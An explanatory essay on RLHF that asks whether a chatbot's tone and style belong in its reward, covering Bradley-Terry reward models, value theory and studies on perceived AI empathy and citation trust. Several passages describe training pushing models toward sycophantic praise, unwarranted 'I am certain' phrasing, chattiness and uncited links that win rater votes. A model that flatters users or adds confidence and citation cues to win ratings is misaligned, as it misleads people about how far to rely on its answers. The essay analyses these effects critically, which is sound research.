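# Whether tone and style are ends in themselves when a chatbot's reply is the deliverable

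## How a chatbot is trained on people's preferences

Most chatbots today run on a large language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of documents to predict the next word of a text. With only this training, the model makes a poor assistant. It may respond to a question with more questions, because documents that contain one question often contain several. Developers therefore train it further, partly on people's judgments. People compare replies, and the developers adjust the model to give more of the kind of reply people choose. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

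People who compare replies respond to both content and style. Style is the wording and layout of a reply: its tone, length, formatting, order and framing. Tone is the attitude that the wording conveys, such as warm, blunt, formal or confident. The general theory of rewards gives one reason to doubt that reactions to style belong in the training at all.

### What a reward should specify

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and changes its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can over time. The designer decides what earns reward. An agent in a maze might lose one point for every step it takes before it gets out, so the quickest escape scores highest. The reward doesn't depend directly on whether the agent turns left or right.

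The textbook rule for designing rewards is to specify what the agent should achieve, not how. In chess, the stock example, the natural reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Because strong players tend to win material, a designer might want to add a bonus for every captured piece. But the agent gets the bonus whether or not the capture helps it win, so it may learn to take pieces even when doing so loses the game. More generally, when a method such as capturing pieces earns its own reward, the agent may pursue it even when it doesn't lead to the outcome the designer wants, such as winning.

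Designers can still use what they know about good play by building it into the agent's starting behaviour, before it receives any reward. Chatbot training has a stage for this.

For chatbots, the rule seems to imply that developers shouldn't reward style. Someone who asks why a program crashes wants the cause of the crash. A friendly opening and a tidy list look like captured pieces in chess, because they often accompany a good answer but a chatbot can produce them without giving one. Whether the comparison holds depends on what a chatbot's reward measures, which depends on how developers make it.

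### From a choice to a score

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* how they trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of OpenAI's ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who began by writing good answers to prompts, the text that users type. They then trained the language model to imitate answers like these, using about 13,000 prompts. This stage gave the model its initial knowledge of how to answer.

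Next, the model produced between four and nine replies to each prompt, and a contractor ranked them. (A rater can be a contractor, a user who clicks on one of two replies, or another model that does the judging.) Four replies make six pairs and nine make 36, and the data record only which reply in each pair ranked higher. The developers used these pairs to train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers in place of human raters, and a learning algorithm altered the language model to raise the scores. After this training, raters preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

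For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic had workers chat with a model. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from that reply. Workers could also mark how strongly they preferred their choice. The researchers discarded the pairs with the weakest preferences and weighted the remaining preferences equally, regardless of strength.

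How does a pile of wins and losses become a score? The usual bridge is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of the course that accompanies his textbook on RLHF, derives it in a few lines. Give every reply a positive strength p, and assume that the chance of A beating B is A's share of their combined strength:

P(A beats B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

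A neural network naturally puts out numbers that may be negative, so write each strength as exp(r), where r is the score. Dividing top and bottom by exp(r_A) gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Lambert gives the example of a prompt for one sentence on why the sky is blue. Reply A names Rayleigh scattering and adds that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than longer ones. Reply B attributes the colour to light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff". Suppose a reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at −0.5 (the scores are invented). The gap is 2, so the predicted probability that a rater chooses A is 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or about 88%. Scores of 11.5 and 9.5 would give the same prediction, because only the gap matters. A gap of 1 corresponds to about 73%, and a gap of 0 to 50%.

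The developers fit the scores by minimising a loss, a measure of how badly the predictions miss. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice. If the rater picks A in the example, the loss is about 0.13 and the scores hardly move. If the rater picks B, the loss is about 2.13 and training moves the scores much more, bringing them closer together. Over many comparisons, the loss is smallest when the gaps between scores correctly predict how often raters choose each reply. Bai and colleagues checked this on comparisons they had held back from training. A reward model trained only on helpfulness data predicted the choices very well, and one that also learned from judgments of harmful replies was slightly under-confident. But they found serious failures once training pushed the chatbot towards much higher scores. The reward is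 therefore only a forecast of how often these raters would prefer a reply, and it is a good one for replies similar to those in the training data.

One more term enters when the developers train the chatbot against this score. They subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, because a reward model is reliable only for replies like those it has learned from. Written out, the quantity to maximise is the average of

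r(prompt, reply) − β × log(probability now / probability under the starting model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, a reply that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start loses about 0.23 from its score. The penalty limits how far the chatbot can go in pursuit of anything raters like, whether accuracy or bullet points. It does not distinguish between them.

### One number for everything

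Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, note that RLHF generally treats the whole reply as one action with one reward. A single score therefore covers both a graceful first sentence and a false date in the third paragraph.

The question raters answer is just as broad. Bai and colleagues mostly let their workers decide what "helpful" meant, because the study's aim was to test training techniques. They did tell the workers that lying is not helpful. The researchers did not expect workers to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred replies with web links that did not work. Agreement between the workers and Anthropic's own researchers averaged about 63 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Ouyang and colleagues reported about 73 per cent agreement among the raters who produced their training data.

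Raters' preference for clear wording was at least partly something the developers asked for. In the instructions for their final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues listed clear language among their examples of helpfulness, along with answers that are not overly long or rambling. The same instructions ranked truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness for most tasks, whereas raters had put helpfulness first during the collection of training data.

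In *Lecture 8*, Lambert lists what a reward model must compress into one number: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the rater's culture and the screen on which the rater made the choice. In one of his examples, an imagined rater compares the bare answer "Paris" with a reply that adds how long the city has been the capital and mentions the Eiffel Tower. Both name the right city, and the rater picks the longer one. The comparison doesn't record whether the rater valued the extra facts or found the one-word answer curt.

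In the blue-sky example, reply A is more informative than reply B and less sloppily worded. Suppose the information accounts for 1.2 of the gap of 2 and the wording for 0.8. A split of 0.2 and 1.8 would produce the same gap, the same predicted choices and the same reward. With enough varied pairs, a reward model can learn roughly how much each feature affects raters' choices, since some pairs will differ mainly in their facts and others mainly in their manner. But it still adds everything up into one score, so a chatbot that gains 0.8 through better wording gets the same reward as if it had gained 0.8 through better information.

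Bai and colleagues compared two replies to a question about how American presidential elections work. One admitted ignorance and suggested a web search. The other gave a fluent account of the Electoral College with wrong figures, including a total of 270 electors (there are 538, and 270 is the number needed to win). The researchers considered the first reply better, but their reward model scored the other much higher. The case is somewhat artificial, since people wrote both replies and the reward model had been trained only on text produced by models. The fluent reply also attempted an answer, and much of it was right, so its advantage was not purely one of style. Its readiness to answer, detail and polish all contributed to the score, and the errors did not outweigh them.

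Comparisons are still a reasonable source of reward. Where a correct answer exists, as in much of mathematics, developers can check for it and reward the replies that get it right. Lambert says developers use preferences when there is no right answer, for example when judging which of two tones is kinder. But a comparison only picks out the better of the replies on offer, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the textbook, so one reply will win even if all of them are wrong.

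### One question, answered before and after

In the appendix *Beyond “Just Style”*, Lambert defends style as part of the value of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He prints two replies to the prompt "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?", both from Tülu 3, a family of openly released models. One reply is from a version that had learned only by imitating example answers, and the other is from a version that was then also trained on preferences. For the preference training, the developers used a length-controlled variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that adjusts the language model directly on chosen and rejected replies, without a separate reward model.

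The earlier reply is about 290 words long, in four plain paragraphs. It defines the term, explains why a hand-written reward function is hard to get right, describes what human trainers contribute, and ends with difficulties and uses. The later reply is nearly twice as long, at about 550 words, even with the control for length. It opens with two paragraphs of prose, followed by a numbered list of five components, a bulleted list of four applications and a numbered list of four challenges. Every item has a bold label. A reader who wants only the drawbacks can find them at a glance in the later reply, but has to get to the last paragraph of the earlier one.

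Lambert describes the information in the two replies as similar, and it mostly is. Both mention the cost and inconsistency of human feedback, and both give robotics and games as applications. But the later reply explains that an agent can infer a reward function from comparisons between pairs, which is the core of the method, while the earlier one only lists preferences among several forms of feedback. The later reply also adds recommendation systems and the risk that somebody games the feedback, and it leaves out prosthetics control, which the earlier one includes. A rater who preferred the later reply might have valued the explanation of pairwise comparison or the layout, or might have taken its length for thoroughness. One pair cannot show what preference training does on average, but this one shows how hard it is to change the presentation without changing the content, even in an example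 chosen to illustrate style.

If the rater chose the second reply because the lists made it easier to follow, then by the chess analogy the training rewarded a method. But the same feature can be a method or part of the outcome, depending on why it is wanted. For example, the designer of a robot arm might give the arm one point for each object it puts in place and deduct a little for jerky motion. The deduction rewards a method if the owner wants smoothness only because it gets more objects into place, but if the owner wants smooth motion for its own sake, it is part of the outcome and belongs in the reward.

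Judging the role of a chatbot's tone requires looking at the deliverable, which is what the user asked for and will use. Sometimes the deliverable is the reply itself. A person who asks for a letter of condolence will send those words, so a cold tone makes the letter bad. Sometimes the deliverable is something the reply describes. A person who asks for a repaired program will run the program, and a warm message about the repair does not make it run. In both cases, the preference training described above scores the text of the reply. Does rewarding tone break the rule against rewarding methods, or is tone part of what the chatbot is meant to achieve?

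## The argument that the text is itself the outcome

A chatbot writes a reply piece by piece, and every piece it adds stays in the reply. The argument that tone belongs to what a chatbot achieves starts from this fact. In steps:

1. A chatbot writes a reply by choosing one word after another.
2. After each choice, the chatbot's situation is the prompt plus the words so far.
3. The finished text therefore contains every choice of words, in order.
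4. When a user asks for a text, the finished text is the outcome.
5. So a judgment of how the text is worded is a judgment of the outcome.

An agent that gets out of a maze in ten steps and one that wanders for three hundred reach the same exit, and nobody can tell from the exit which route either took. When a chatbot writes a letter, however, its choices of wording remain in the finished text. If it wrote a curt second sentence, the recipient reads a curt second sentence. A designer could therefore reward a gentler one and still follow the rule of rewarding what an agent achieves, not how.

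The first three steps describe the mechanics of writing and are largely uncontroversial. Most of the difficulties arise in the fourth, which depends on what the user wants.

### The formal version

Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, set out a standard mathematical model of this process, a Markov decision process. It describes a task as a series of states, with an action in each state that leads to the next. Call the prompt x, and call the tokens (the words or parts of words that the model produces) y_0, y_1, y_2 and so on. The state before step t is

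s_t = (x, y_0, …, y_{t−1})

and the action a_t is the next token, y_t. The next state is the old one with y_t added at the end. Every token earns zero except the last, a marker that ends the reply, which earns the reward R(x, y) for the reply as a whole.

Suppose the prompt is "How should I sign off?" and the reply is "Kind regards", with one token for each word. The first state is the prompt alone, the second is the prompt plus "Kind", and the third is the prompt plus "Kind regards". The third state contains, in order, the token the model chose at each step.

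The same is true of any reply. Let m be a rule that scores the steps by which the visible text came about. It might deduct a point for each exclamation mark, or add one if an apology comes before the explanation. The final state s_n lists the prompt and all the tokens in order, so (as long as it is clear where the prompt ends) it fixes every earlier state and action. There is therefore always a function g such that

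m(s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, …, s_n) = g(s_n)

For every rule that scores the process of writing, some rule that uses only the finished text gives the same scores. This isn't true of the maze if the state is just the agent's position, because a rule that counts steps must score the short route and the long one differently, even though both end in the same state.

An important exception is the reasoning that many models now write out before they reply, which the user may never see. Two runs can produce the same visible answer even if one worked through a calculation and the other guessed correctly, so a reward for careful hidden reasoning is a reward for method. There may be good reasons to give that reward, but the argument above isn't one of them. It also doesn't apply to anything else that leaves no trace in the visible text, such as how long the model took.

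### Flattery is in the text too

One objection to the formal argument is that it applies equally to bad rules. Let m count the compliments to the user in a reply. The final state contains every compliment, so a function g exists for this rule too, as it does for rules that reward spelling mistakes or false dates. The formal argument is a reply to the claim that style must be a method simply because it is style, but it is not a reason to reward one style over another.

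A designer can produce the same result for the maze by giving the agent a log of its moves and counting the log as part of the state. A penalty for left turns is then a judgment of the final state, although the designer still only wants the agent to get out. The letter differs from the log because somebody wants the letter, but that difference doesn't appear in the mathematics. The mathematics also doesn't distinguish the reply from the hidden reasoning, since both are part of the model's final state.

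Researchers also write the model in more than one way. *CPGD* (2025), a paper on training methods, presents both the token-by-token version and the one Lambert and Calandra described, in which the whole reply is one action. Rewarding tone in the whole-reply version means rewarding a feature of the action, which sounds like rewarding how the chatbot behaves. In the token-by-token version, it means rewarding a feature of the final state, which sounds like rewarding what the chatbot achieves. The same reply can earn the same reward in both versions, so whether tone counts as outcome or method can't depend on which notation a researcher prefers.

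Whether a feature of the text is an end in itself depends, as with the robot arm's smooth motion, on why the designer wants it. One test is to hold fixed everything the feature leads to and ask whether the designer would still care about it. For example, a developer might reward headings in contract summaries so that tenants will understand their leases. If tenants understood an unbroken page equally well, the developer would have no further use for the headings. They are a method, even though they are visible in the text. A developer who wants people to enjoy talking to the chatbot may care about a joke differently, because hearing the joke is part of the enjoyment.

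This test shows what counts as an outcome for a given designer, and a designer can want bad things. If a company wanted its chatbot to flatter people, flattery would be part of the outcome for that company, but it might still leave users worse off.

### Three claims about style

Someone who defends rewarding style may be making any of three claims:

- Style is part of the outcome. The user asked for a text, and its wording and layout belong to what the user asked for.
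- Style is wanted for its own sake. Somebody would want it even if it led to nothing further.
- A rating of style measures its value well. When a rater prefers one wording to another, the preferred wording usually is the better one for the person who will use the text.

The numbered argument supports at most the claim that style is part of the outcome. It doesn't follow that style is wanted for its own sake, as a distinction from moral philosophy shows.

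Christine Korsgaard's *Two distinctions in goodness* (1996, first published in 1983) separates two contrasts that philosophers often merge. The first is between ends and means. People value some things for their own sakes and others, such as tools and money, for the sake of something else. The second is between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness, and concerns whether a thing's goodness comes from the thing itself or from some other source. In a passage that Michael Pakaluk quotes in *Distinguished Distinctions* (2007), Korsgaard insists that "intrinsically good" does not by definition mean "valued for its own sake", so knowing where a thing's goodness comes from does not settle how people value it.

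Being part of a text, like being intrinsically good, does not make something an end in itself. For example, written instructions for changing a light fitting ought to begin with switching off the power. Instructions in the wrong order would be bad instructions, so the order, which is an aspect of style, is part of the outcome. But the reader wants that order only because it prevents an electric shock.

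Korsgaard's example of a gorgeously enamelled frying pan, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*, complicates the argument. The pan's owner may treasure it for its own sake, but partly because of its role in the kitchen. Korsgaard describes such luxurious instruments as "valued for their own sakes under the condition of their usefulness". Much good style in chatbot replies may be like this. A reader can enjoy the elegance of an explanation of why the sky is blue, apart from any help it gives in understanding, and lose that pleasure on learning that the explanation is wrong. So even if readers want elegance for its own sake, that doesn't mean it should earn the same reward in every reply. In the invented blue-sky example, better wording added 0.8 to a reply's score. A reward model that added 0.8 for polish whether or not the explanation was right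 would be rewarding polish even when the condition of usefulness wasn't met.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, criticize Korsgaard's talk of a "source" of goodness because it can mean either the features that make an object good or whatever makes those features count. They compare a legal move in chess. The move is legal because of where the pieces stand, but the positions matter only because of the conventions of the game. Similarly, a poem's rhymes are in the poem, but their value may depend on readers who care about rhyme. So style isn't worthless just because its value depends on people's tastes, but being part of the text isn't enough to make it valuable.

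### A poem, two letters and a boiling point

The three claims come apart when applied to particular requests.

When someone asks for a poem about a harbour at night, style is plainly part of the outcome, since a prose summary of the poem would leave out most of what the person asked for. People who read poems for pleasure, at least, also want the style for its own sake. A rating is as reliable here as it ever gets, because the rater can see the whole deliverable and has nothing outside the text to check. It can still be wrong if the rater reads in a hurry or likes a jingle that the user would find childish.

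Tone is also part of the outcome when someone asks for a letter of condolence to a colleague's widow, though it is harder to say whether the sender wants the warmth for its own sake. The warmth is partly a means of comforting the widow. But a sender who learned that she would never open the letter might still feel that a brusque one was wrong, because the occasion calls for warmth. The rating is weaker evidence here than it was for the poem, because the rater doesn't know the widow and can only guess how she would take the words.

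A formal complaint to an airline is a different case. A breezy letter wouldn't meet the customer's request, but the customer wants formality because it may help to get a refund. If a breezy letter were just as likely to get the refund, most customers would lose nothing by sending it. A rater can easily see whether the letter is formal, but the rating is a poor measure of the formality's value because the rater can't see whether the airline pays.

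The last example is a user who asks for the boiling point of water. The deliverable is a number with its unit, and perhaps the condition that it holds at sea-level pressure. Many different sentences could deliver it equally well. A friendly greeting before the number is part of the final state, as the formal argument says, but the user didn't ask for it. The fourth premise fails here because the user wanted a fact, and the text only conveys it. The premise fails more seriously for work such as the repaired program, which isn't in the text at all. A comparison between two correct replies will still produce a winner, but only features like the greeting are left to decide it.

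Some of the wording matters even in a simple factual answer. "Water boils at 100 °C" and "I think it's around 100 °C" contain the same number, but the second expresses doubt. If the chatbot has no reason for doubt, the hesitant tone misleads the user about how much to rely on the answer.

### Lambert's case against "just style"

The boiling-point example is relevant to Lambert's defence of style against an old criticism of RLHF. Early on, the method was reputed to be "just style transfer", meaning that it changed how a model presented information and little else. Lambert thinks this reputation held the field back because people associate style with superficiality. He replies that style is a lasting source of human value, since authors can produce new bestsellers by retelling known stories. His example is *Sapiens*, Yuval Noah Harari's history of humankind. He adds that style is "intertwined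 with what the information is".

That last claim is right about the hesitant reply, where the tone is itself information. It's also right about order and emphasis, since a doctor's letter that mentions a tumour in the last line, after a page on diet, misleads the patient about what matters. But it can't be true of every feature of style, because Lambert can sensibly say of the two Tülu 3 replies that the layout changed while the information stayed much the same. *Sapiens* is an awkward example for the same reason. Anyone retelling history selects and interprets, so the book's success isn't due to style alone.

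Lambert also makes an argument that doesn't depend on information. Meta's Llama 3 Instruct models did extremely well on Arena, a public site where users vote between replies from two unnamed models. Lambert says the accepted explanation is that they had a more fun personality and were more succinct and clever than their contemporaries. If RLHF simply makes models more fun, he argues, "that is delivered value". In effect, he is saying that style can be wanted for its own sake. That is reasonable for a product many people use for conversation, though the explanation of Llama 3's success is a shared impression among people in the field, not an experimental finding.

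Lambert does not claim that ratings measure the value of style well, and much of his evidence suggests that they don't. He uses "chattiness" for long replies with heavy formatting, emojis and bulleted lists. He writes that longer answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to people who evaluate them quickly. The problem became so common that the designers of AlpacaEval and WildBench, two automatic tests of chatbots, added corrections for length. Some developers pushed preference training so far that their small models appeared to beat GPT-4 on such tests, but few people used them. Lambert also quotes the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models, who found that preference training improved results in human comparisons but worsened them on benchmarks.

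He contrasts these with cases where developers struck a better balance. Starling Beta, a model from March 2024, rose ten places on Arena after preference training. Its replies grew longer, but Lambert judged that the extra length helped the raters. Choosing among several versions, Olmo 3's developers preferred one with higher scores in mathematics, coding and reasoning to the ones that did best on chat tests. That choice makes sense only if a developer thinks the chat score leaves out something users need.

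### When the mind behind the words matters

The letter of condolence raises a further objection to the fourth premise. People value some texts partly for the state of mind behind them. The recipient of an apology may value it differently depending on whether the sender is sorry or just copied the same words off a card. The formal model treats both apologies as the same final state, and a reward that depends only on prompt and reply must score them equally.

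Philosophers have described this kind of value in different ways. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, imagines a man, Rudolph, who values his wedding ring for its association with his marriage. He values it neither simply for its own sake nor for its effects, so Langton adds to Korsgaard's list the possibility of valuing a thing for the sake of something else to which it is related. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen would allow that such a relation can make a thing valuable for its own sake. A dress may be valuable in this way because Princess Diana owned it, or a painting because it is the original. On either account, an exact copy lacks the value. If apologies work like this, part of what the recipient wants is outside the text.

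Psychologists have tested something close to this by varying who people believe wrote a supportive message. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked people to describe a difficult experience, then gave each of them a reply from either Microsoft's Bing Chat or another person, sometimes misstating the source. People felt more heard when the reply really came from the AI, and less heard when they believed it did. Wakslak said the two effects were fairly similar in size (Labroots, 2024).

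In *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, Rubin and colleagues (2025) used only replies written by an AI. Across nine studies with 6,282 participants, people described their own emotional situations and received replies labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. They rated the replies with the human label as more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive feelings and fewer negative ones. A student's plan to repeat one of the studies, *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, cites about 800 participants and an effect of 0.34 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating from the human-label group would be higher than one from the AI-label group about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

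In a medical setting, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, took 65 questions that patients had posted on an online forum, each with one reply from a physician and one from ChatGPT. Each of 1,454 participants imagined being the patient, read one question and one reply, and rated the reply from 1 to 5. The researchers told them, truly or falsely, that a physician or a chatbot had written it. These are the average ratings for empathy:

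| Who wrote the reply | Participants told "physician" | Participants told "chatbot" |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |

The label changed the rating of the same ChatGPT replies by 0.35 points. The difference between ChatGPT's text and the physicians' text was about one point under either label, so the words mattered roughly three times as much as the belief about who wrote them. The label's effect may not be entirely about the author's feelings, because participants also rated the quality of the information in the ChatGPT replies higher when they believed a physician had written them (4.19 against 3.94). Most people can't check medical advice for themselves, so a physician's name gives them a reason to trust it.

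Rubin and colleagues' study fits the objection better. Its label was simply "human", and they found that the effect came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's emotions and caring about them. These are the replies whose worth would depend most on whether anyone felt something.

Some experiments find little effect. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) used 100 pieces of advice to a friend facing a break-up, half written by people and half by GPT-4. They told participants that the advice came from humans or from AI, or gave no source. In the first experiment, with a final sample of 641 people, GPT-4's advice averaged 4.13 out of 5 for overall quality under the human label and 3.91 under the AI label. Scores for three kinds of empathy also fell slightly, but none of the label effects met the strict threshold the researchers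 had set. The smallest drop, from 3.34 to 3.23, was on whether the author seemed to share the friend's emotions, though if the objection were right, we would expect the largest drop there. But these participants were judging advice to somebody else, while those in the Rubin studies were reading replies to their own troubles, and whether an author cares may matter less to people who aren't being addressed.

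For some texts the author seems not to matter, since a reader can weigh an argument without asking whether its author was sincere. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*, reports an experiment in which over 1,500 Americans read messages about public policy. The messages shifted their views by almost ten percentage points on average, regardless of whether the label named an AI or a human expert.

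The fourth premise holds for some texts and only partly for others. A complaint to an airline can succeed no matter who drafted it. A condolence letter is supposed to express the sender's sympathy, and a chatbot can supply the words for sympathy that the sender really feels. Even then, the reader's beliefs about who drafted the letter may matter. Rubin and colleagues found that people who suspected an AI had helped with a supposedly human reply rated it as less empathic and supportive. These suspicions were not randomly assigned, however, so some people may have suspected AI because they already found the reply unempathic.

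In training, both replies in a comparison usually come from a chatbot, so a general dislike of machine sympathy can't by itself decide which one wins. But it may still be relevant to which kind of warmth deserves a reward. "That must have been frightening" shows that the chatbot has picked up what the user described. Much of the value of "I felt sick when I read this" depends on whether it is true, which a rater can't tell from the words alone.

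## Four reasons why a style earns a higher rating

A rater who prefers the warmer of two replies may think that the user asked for warmth, or that it would make a worried user feel better. The rater may also assume that the warmer reply is the more careful one, or enjoy reading it more. The reward model learns to score warmth higher in every case, although only some of these are good reasons.

Each reason corresponds to a role that a style feature can play:

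- A requested feature is a style that the user asked for or that the kind of text requires, such as formality in a legal letter.
- An effect on the reader is a change that the style causes in the reader, such as understanding, comfort or a better decision.
- A cue is a style feature that the rater takes as a sign of a quality the rater can't see.
- Momentary appeal is pleasure in reading a reply that the reader would not endorse on knowing all the facts.

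### A reply to a tenant

Suppose a tenant moved out two months ago and her landlord still has her deposit of £900. She tells a chatbot that he doesn't answer her emails, and asks for numbered steps to follow. This is the reply (both the reply and the law in it are invented):

> This is a stressful situation, but you have a good chance of getting your money back. You clearly know your rights, and asking now was a very smart move. I am certain your landlord has broken section 12 of the Tenancy Deposits Act, which gives him 14 days to return the money.
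>
> 1. Write to him, name the sum and set a deadline of seven days.
> 2. Attach the photographs you took when you moved out.
> 3. If he still doesn't pay, file a claim in the small claims court.

A rater compares it with a plainer reply that gives the same advice in one paragraph, and chooses the one above.

The user asked for numbered steps, and the rater can see both the request and the list, so the rater can judge this part without guessing. The rater can still get it wrong by overlooking the request or disliking lists. A less obvious error comes later, if the reward model learns from many such votes that lists are good in general and the chatbot starts writing them for people who never asked.

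A style can be an end in itself only when the user asks for it, and even then it often isn't. The tenant who asked for numbered steps probably wants to tick off what she has done, and she wouldn't miss the numbers if she could work through a paragraph just as easily. But someone who asks for a sonnet may want the fourteen lines for their own sake. The chatbot should number the tenant's steps either way, because she asked for numbers and knows better than the rater how she likes to read.

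The reassurance in the first sentence matters for its effect on the reader. The rater sees a kind sentence, but doesn't see whether the tenant felt calmer, or whether she then wrote the letter or put it off. People want comfort for its own sake, but the sentence is only a means to it. A researcher could measure how well it works by giving some tenants the reply with the sentence and others the reply without it, then asking how worried they felt and counting how many sent the letter. A rater has to guess the result, probably from their own reaction, which may differ from that of a tenant missing £900. The sentence also contains a forecast, and if the tenant left the flat badly damaged, her chances may be poor and the comfort misplaced.

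Most raters won't look up the law, but they may take the confident reference to section 12 and the deadline as a cue that the chatbot has got the law right. If the reference is correct, it is also useful in itself, because the tenant can quote it in her letter. The words "I am certain" are useful only as evidence about the claim, and a rater who can't check the claim can't tell whether that evidence is reliable.

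The praise has momentary appeal. The tenant wrote only that her landlord ignores her emails, which doesn't show that she knows her rights, but a rater who imagines being in her place may still enjoy the compliment. A rater who relies on a cue is at least trying to judge something that matters, so better information would improve the judgment. The pleasure of unearned praise is no guide to the rest of the reply, and a developer should keep it out of the reward altogether. Such praise can also do harm. If waiting two months weakened the tenant's case, calling her timing smart is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

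One feature can earn a higher rating for several reasons at once. The tenant asked for the numbered steps, they may make the advice easier to follow, and a rater may also take them as a sign of careful thought, so a single vote for the reply rewards all three.

### What the tenant would choose with hindsight

A style deserves its higher rating if the user would still prefer it after learning everything the rater cannot see.

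A tenant who knew everything wouldn't need advice or comfort, so we can instead ask her a year later, when she knows what the law was, whether the landlord paid and how the chatbot talks to other people. She compares two versions of the reply that differ in one feature and chooses the one her earlier self should have received.

She would probably keep the numbered steps, since nothing she has learned counts against them. She would keep the reassurance if it gave her the nerve to write the letter, but not if it led her to wait. She would keep "I am certain" if section 12 exists and covers her case, because the confidence was then justified and may have helped her to act. Otherwise, she would much rather have read "I think, but check this". A rater who rewards certainty without knowing the facts may therefore be rewarding something useless or harmful. The praise would no longer please her if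 she found that the chatbot calls nearly everyone smart.

Some people might know all this and still like the praise. Its appeal to them isn't momentary, because they endorse it with full knowledge. When a user asks for a pep talk, encouragement is a requested feature. Under the test, that choice belongs to the user, even if a developer finds compliments tasteless.

A style can pass the test without being an end in itself. For example, the steps and the reassurance can both pass even if the tenant wants them only for what they lead to.

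### "I am certain" and a row of citations

Cues matter even in the plainest factual answers. Whether "Water boils at 100 °C" is true depends on how water behaves, whether "I am certain" is justified depends on how reliable the chatbot is on such questions, and whether a row of citations supports the answer depends on what the cited pages contain. The formal argument was right that the finished text contains every choice of words, but the facts that would make those words true lie outside it. A rater can therefore read the whole text and still misjudge whether the answer is true, which matters most.

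A cue may be good evidence until training rewards it. Suppose that half of a chatbot's answers are right, and that "I am certain" appears in 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones (the figures are invented). Out of 100 answers, 40 right ones and 10 wrong ones contain the phrase, so an answer that contains it is right four times in five. Raters do well to prefer such answers. The reward model then learns to score the phrase highly, and because a chatbot can add it to any answer, training spreads it to wrong answers too. Say it now appears in 95% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. Since right and wrong answers are equally common, the share of right answers among those with the phrase is

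0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51

That is hardly better than the 50% a rater could assume without reading the phrase. The chatbot is no more accurate than before, but a reward model that was trained on the older comparisons still scores the phrase as if it were good evidence.

Citations ought to hold up better, because a reader can follow them. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, examined whether users reward citations that don't support the text. They ran a public site where people put their own questions to two unnamed chatbots with web search and voted for the better reply. In seven weeks they collected more than 24,000 conversations and about 12,000 votes. To see which features went with winning, they added a term to the Bradley–Terry formula. With one feature, it becomes

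P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B + β × d)))

r_A and r_B are the strengths of the two chatbots, d is the normalised difference between their replies in that feature, and β measures how strongly that difference is associated with the votes. The number of citations had a β of 0.21, so replies with more citations tended to win.

The researchers then had a language model judge whether each cited page in about 800 of the conversations supported the claim attached to it, was irrelevant to it or contradicted it. β was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. With either value, a reply that is one unit ahead on the scale has a 57% chance of beating a reply from an equally strong chatbot. Contradicting citations had no significant effect, so there was no clear sign that users punished them.

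These are correlations. A reply with many citations may also be longer or better researched, and length had a larger coefficient of its own, at 0.33. For some of the "irrelevant" citations, the claim departed only subtly from the source, and a reader might reasonably give credit for those. The number of citations mattered most when people asked for analysis, and had no significant effect when they asked for practical guidance, such as how to renew a passport. The tenant also asked for practical guidance, so adding links might have done little to raise the rating of the reply she got.

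*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports an experiment on whether citations themselves cause trust. In it, 4,927 American adults read search answers on nine subjects, such as inflation and vaccine schedules. The researchers added reference links to some of the answers at random. The links raised trust on average, and broken or invented links raised it about as much as valid ones. However, the increase was statistically significant for only three of the nine subjects when each was analyzed separately.

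Li and Aral also tested coloured highlighting that showed how confident the AI was in each part of its answer. The highlighting lowered trust, even when it marked high-confidence passages in green as well as low-confidence ones in orange. Participants rated how much they trusted an answer rather than choosing between two replies for training. But if raters react the same way, they will tend to choose replies that show uncertainty less often than replies that leave it out.

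People seem to notice some bad citations. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, while others saw one or five. The citations were either web pages that matched the answer or random links taken from other people's questions. Citations raised trust, but five raised it no more than one did, and random links raised it less than matching ones. A random link about a different subject may be easier to spot than the invented references in Li and Aral's experiment, which could explain why the two results differ.

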